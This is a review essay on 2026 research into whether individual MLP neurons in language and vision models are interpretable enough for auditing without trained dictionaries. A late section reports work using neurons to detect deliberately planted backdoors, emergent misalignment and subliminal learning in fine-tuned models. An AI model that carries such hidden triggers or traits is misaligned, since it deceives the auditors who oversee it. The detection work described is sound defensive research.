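Researchers train dictionaries because they think a model's own neurons each respond to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. In 2026, several groups challenged this view, at least for MLP neurons in language models. If they are right, an auditor could name those neurons, measure their effects and trace them back to the input without training a dictionary.

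Working with neurons directly would save a lot of work. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, and a widely used set of autoencoders for it has eight times as many latents. Each autoencoder has about 268 million weights, so covering the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream in all 32 layers takes nearly 26 billion, over three times as many as the model itself. Using neurons would also avoid reconstruction error, absorption introduced by the dictionary, and units that depend on the seed of a second training run. The auditor would still have to name each neuron correctly and show what it does.

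### Counting the right neurons

Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than latents to explain the model's behaviour in their tests of subject-verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons counted the wrong neurons and estimated their effects poorly.

An MLP first computes a list of hidden activations, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. It then multiplies each activation by a fixed output vector and adds up the results. Earlier comparisons treated the positions in this sum as the neurons. Suppose a hidden neuron for plural subjects has the output vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). When only that neuron is active, all four positions in the output change, so a researcher who counts positions would count four neurons instead of one.

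Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. Circuits of hidden neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits of output positions, but somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

RelP, a different way to estimate effects, closed the remaining gap. It replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a fixed number, chosen so that the result for the current input stays the same. In the earlier example, the classifier capped the open-water latent's activation of 4 at 1, and attribution patching estimated the latent's effect as zero. Replacing the cap with multiplication by 0.25 also turns 4 into 1, and the estimated effect of deleting the latent becomes 0.25 × (0 − 4) = −1, which is correct. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed ten in these tests.

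With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 hidden neurons, and the same neuron at two tokens counts as two. Neurons also worked well when Arora and colleagues searched for circuits using single sentences instead of matched pairs. This matters for an audit because someone who can write matched pairs usually already suspects a concept.

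These results cover only language models and agreement, a narrow grammatical task. Kim and colleagues had found that latents did far better than neurons in image models, but they studied the residual stream, whose positions are also sums of many contributions. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how well hidden neurons would do on images.

### Dallas and Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in a different model using a transcoder.

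The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

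The tests are convincing for the 23 neurons, but the other 234 also passed the threshold for a large effect. An auditor couldn't assume they were harmless just because their descriptions were less clear. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so these circuits, like attribution graphs, don't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

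### One main job per pole

Cammarata makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. In many recent language models, a hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. It passes one, the gate, through a smooth function similar to the ReLU and multiplies the result by the other sum. If the function returns 2 and the other sum is 3, the activation is 6. If the other sum is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron's contribution to later layers reverses direction.

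A neuron's two poles can respond to unrelated inputs, so a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two clean poles. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have one job. If clean poles were spread at random, about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and many of those neurons could still have two jobs.

Even so, the estimate is far from what researchers found in 2023. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score the interpretability of neurons from their small model, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

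According to the essay, the figures depend on the layer, on how weak an activation still counts, and on whether, say, similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool used in the audit also sometimes made neurons look more mixed than they were. It reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

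Auditors can't simply ignore weak activations, because a shortcut may affect the output through many neurons that each respond slightly. Weak activations are also where neurons did worse than latents in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test.

### Cats, cars and older networks

Cammarata also reinterprets the image-model evidence that he, Chris Olah and others published in *Zoom In*. That paper described a neuron that responds to cats and cars, and found no property that the two share. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both contain, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, "cats and cars" was a poor label, and a classifier that uses this neuron relies on the V shape. An auditor could test this by adding V shapes to photographs of other things.

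The other example was the car detector whose output spreads over neurons for dogs. In 2020, the researchers thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This removes a famous example of superposition, though the toy models still show that training can produce it.

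Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the mixture less arbitrary, but an auditor would still want to know whether "iy" in an unrelated word or a passage about home repairs had affected the output.

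In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% were. This is encouraging for people who build new models but less useful to an auditor with an existing classifier, since a retrained copy may rely on different inputs.

Neuron-based audits may work poorly on some older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet were less complete and less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

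### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP is divided into many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

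An average increase this small could hide a large effect on rare inputs. Suppose every token starts with the same loss. If the ablation multiplied the loss on one token in 100 by 3.9 and left the rest unchanged, the average loss would also rise by 2.9%. A shortcut that matters in one case in a thousand could easily have too little effect on the average to notice.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into modes by which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

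Language-model agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage when the comparison was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

For example, suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado, but its description is "US states". The judge sees 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 random ones. Two of the random passages mention another state, so the judge gets 198 of the 200 right, or 99%. If passages about Utah and Nevada replace the random ones, the judge wrongly expects the neuron to fire on all of them, and its accuracy falls to 50%. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats applicants from Colorado differently needs this harder comparison.

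Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor measure of performance on rare events. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, only about 2% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron.

Two other tests were more demanding. In one, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron and substituted these guesses for its activations. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. In the other, agents used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This second result is good evidence that the description identifies something the neuron responds to, though the neuron may also respond to other things.

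### Larger models use more neurons

A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those that are not mixtures of experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
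|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons. These results are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because their circuits had to reproduce only one choice between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai required the neurons to preserve nearly all of the model's predictions. Auditing a single decision is closer to reproducing the verb choice, so it may need far fewer neurons than the table suggests.

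The reply also questions the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had kept all of its neurons active. Counting those neurons raises the share left active from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12%.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there will seem to respond only to legal text, even if it would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

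### The "John" neuron

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. This contribution is always the neuron's activation times its fixed output vector. Shone and Dunlap interpret the vector with the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

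Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning in most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" when the prompt is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so an auditor who read only that description would miss what the neuron does.

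The neuron's effect on the output has one meaning, but two unrelated things in the input activate it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs or having a single causal role. The "John" neuron seems to meet only the second. The 1% figure therefore makes it easier to predict what a neuron will do, but it doesn't resolve the old problem that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, which is what matters for an audit of inputs.

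The bird classifier can have the same problem. Suppose a late neuron's activation is the amount of webbed feet plus the amount of open water, and the classifier adds this activation to the waterbird score. The neuron's only effect is to raise the waterbird score, whether it responds to webbed feet, which are a legitimate cue, or to open water, which is a shortcut.

| Photograph | Neuron's contribution | After deleting the neuron | After removing only its input from water |
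|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, open water | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Webbed feet, lawn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No webbed feet, open water | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the neuron removes the evidence from the feet along with the shortcut. To repair the classifier, the auditor has to trace the neuron's activation back another step and remove only the part that comes from water. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) similarly splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons, one for each circuit that activates it. Tigges and colleagues group activations into modes for much the same purpose. Either method might separate the password tool from the Gospel.

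A dictionary might not avoid the problem. The neuron adds the same direction for both prompts, so an autoencoder trained on that MLP's output could well learn a single "John" latent that fires on both. The preeclampsia latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku also had several causes.

### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by reading what activates each one and what it contributes, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Latents had similarly underperformed probes.

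The comparison of fine-tuned models is more relevant to auditing. When a developer fine-tunes a model, each neuron keeps its place, so an auditor can compare it directly with the same neuron in the original. Two separately trained dictionaries don't line up like this. Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems:

- Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger in the input sets off.
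- Some had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect known as emergent misalignment.
- Some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, which researchers call subliminal learning.

The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Of these, backdoors are the most like shortcuts, because the auditor is looking for an input that the model relies on. But a planted trigger is new to the fine-tuned model, whereas a shortcut may use features the model already had.

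In the chest drain experiment, for example, Fel and colleagues trained only the readout, so the neurons did not change and the classifier learned its shortcut entirely in the readout's weights. If the auditor had compared the neurons before and after training, they would have found no difference. They would have had to examine which neurons the readout used.

### The choice of text

A model may also look readable because researchers tested it on easy material. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, and suggests also trying text with patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading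 the prompt alone does.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same problem in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. The problem affects audits even when they use the right dataset. Suppose a neuron in an X-ray classifier fires on ordinary lung markings in 5% of images and on a chest drain in another 0.1%. A description that mentions only lung markings covers 98% of the images on which the neuron fires, so it would do well on most tests but miss the drain shortcut.

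An auditor can look for such gaps by checking the descriptions on text or images that are unusual for the model's task. The auditor needs some idea of which kinds of input are rare in the ordinary data, but doesn't have to guess the shortcut.

### Where superposition may remain

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions and some sharp criticism. In the news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have accurate labels, because an auditor also has to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce a decision.

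Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be partly right. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 459,000 hidden neurons all add to the same 4,096 numbers. If the MLP neurons were also in superposition, Linsefors argues, interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a method for splitting a model into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. This evidence for a difference between the residual stream and the MLP neurons is indirect.

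If Linsefors is right, an auditor could read hidden neurons without a dictionary, but not single positions in the residual stream. The bird and X-ray classifiers make their decisions from the image network's final output, so an auditor using neurons would have to trace the score back from that output to the hidden neurons in every layer.

A list of MLP neurons might still omit the effect of a word the classifier relies on, because attention also adds to the residual stream and can copy information from one token to another without passing it through an MLP. To find such effects, auditors would need to examine attention as well, or train a dictionary on the residual stream, which includes contributions from both attention and MLPs.

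Arora and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of dictionary compare it with hidden neurons, which seems a reasonable minimum. For auditors, a good place to start would be the professor and nurse biographies, where neurons did much worse than latents. That comparison apparently used output positions rather than hidden neurons, so someone could repeat it with hidden neurons and RelP, and ask people who don't know about the planted shortcut to decide which neurons to remove.
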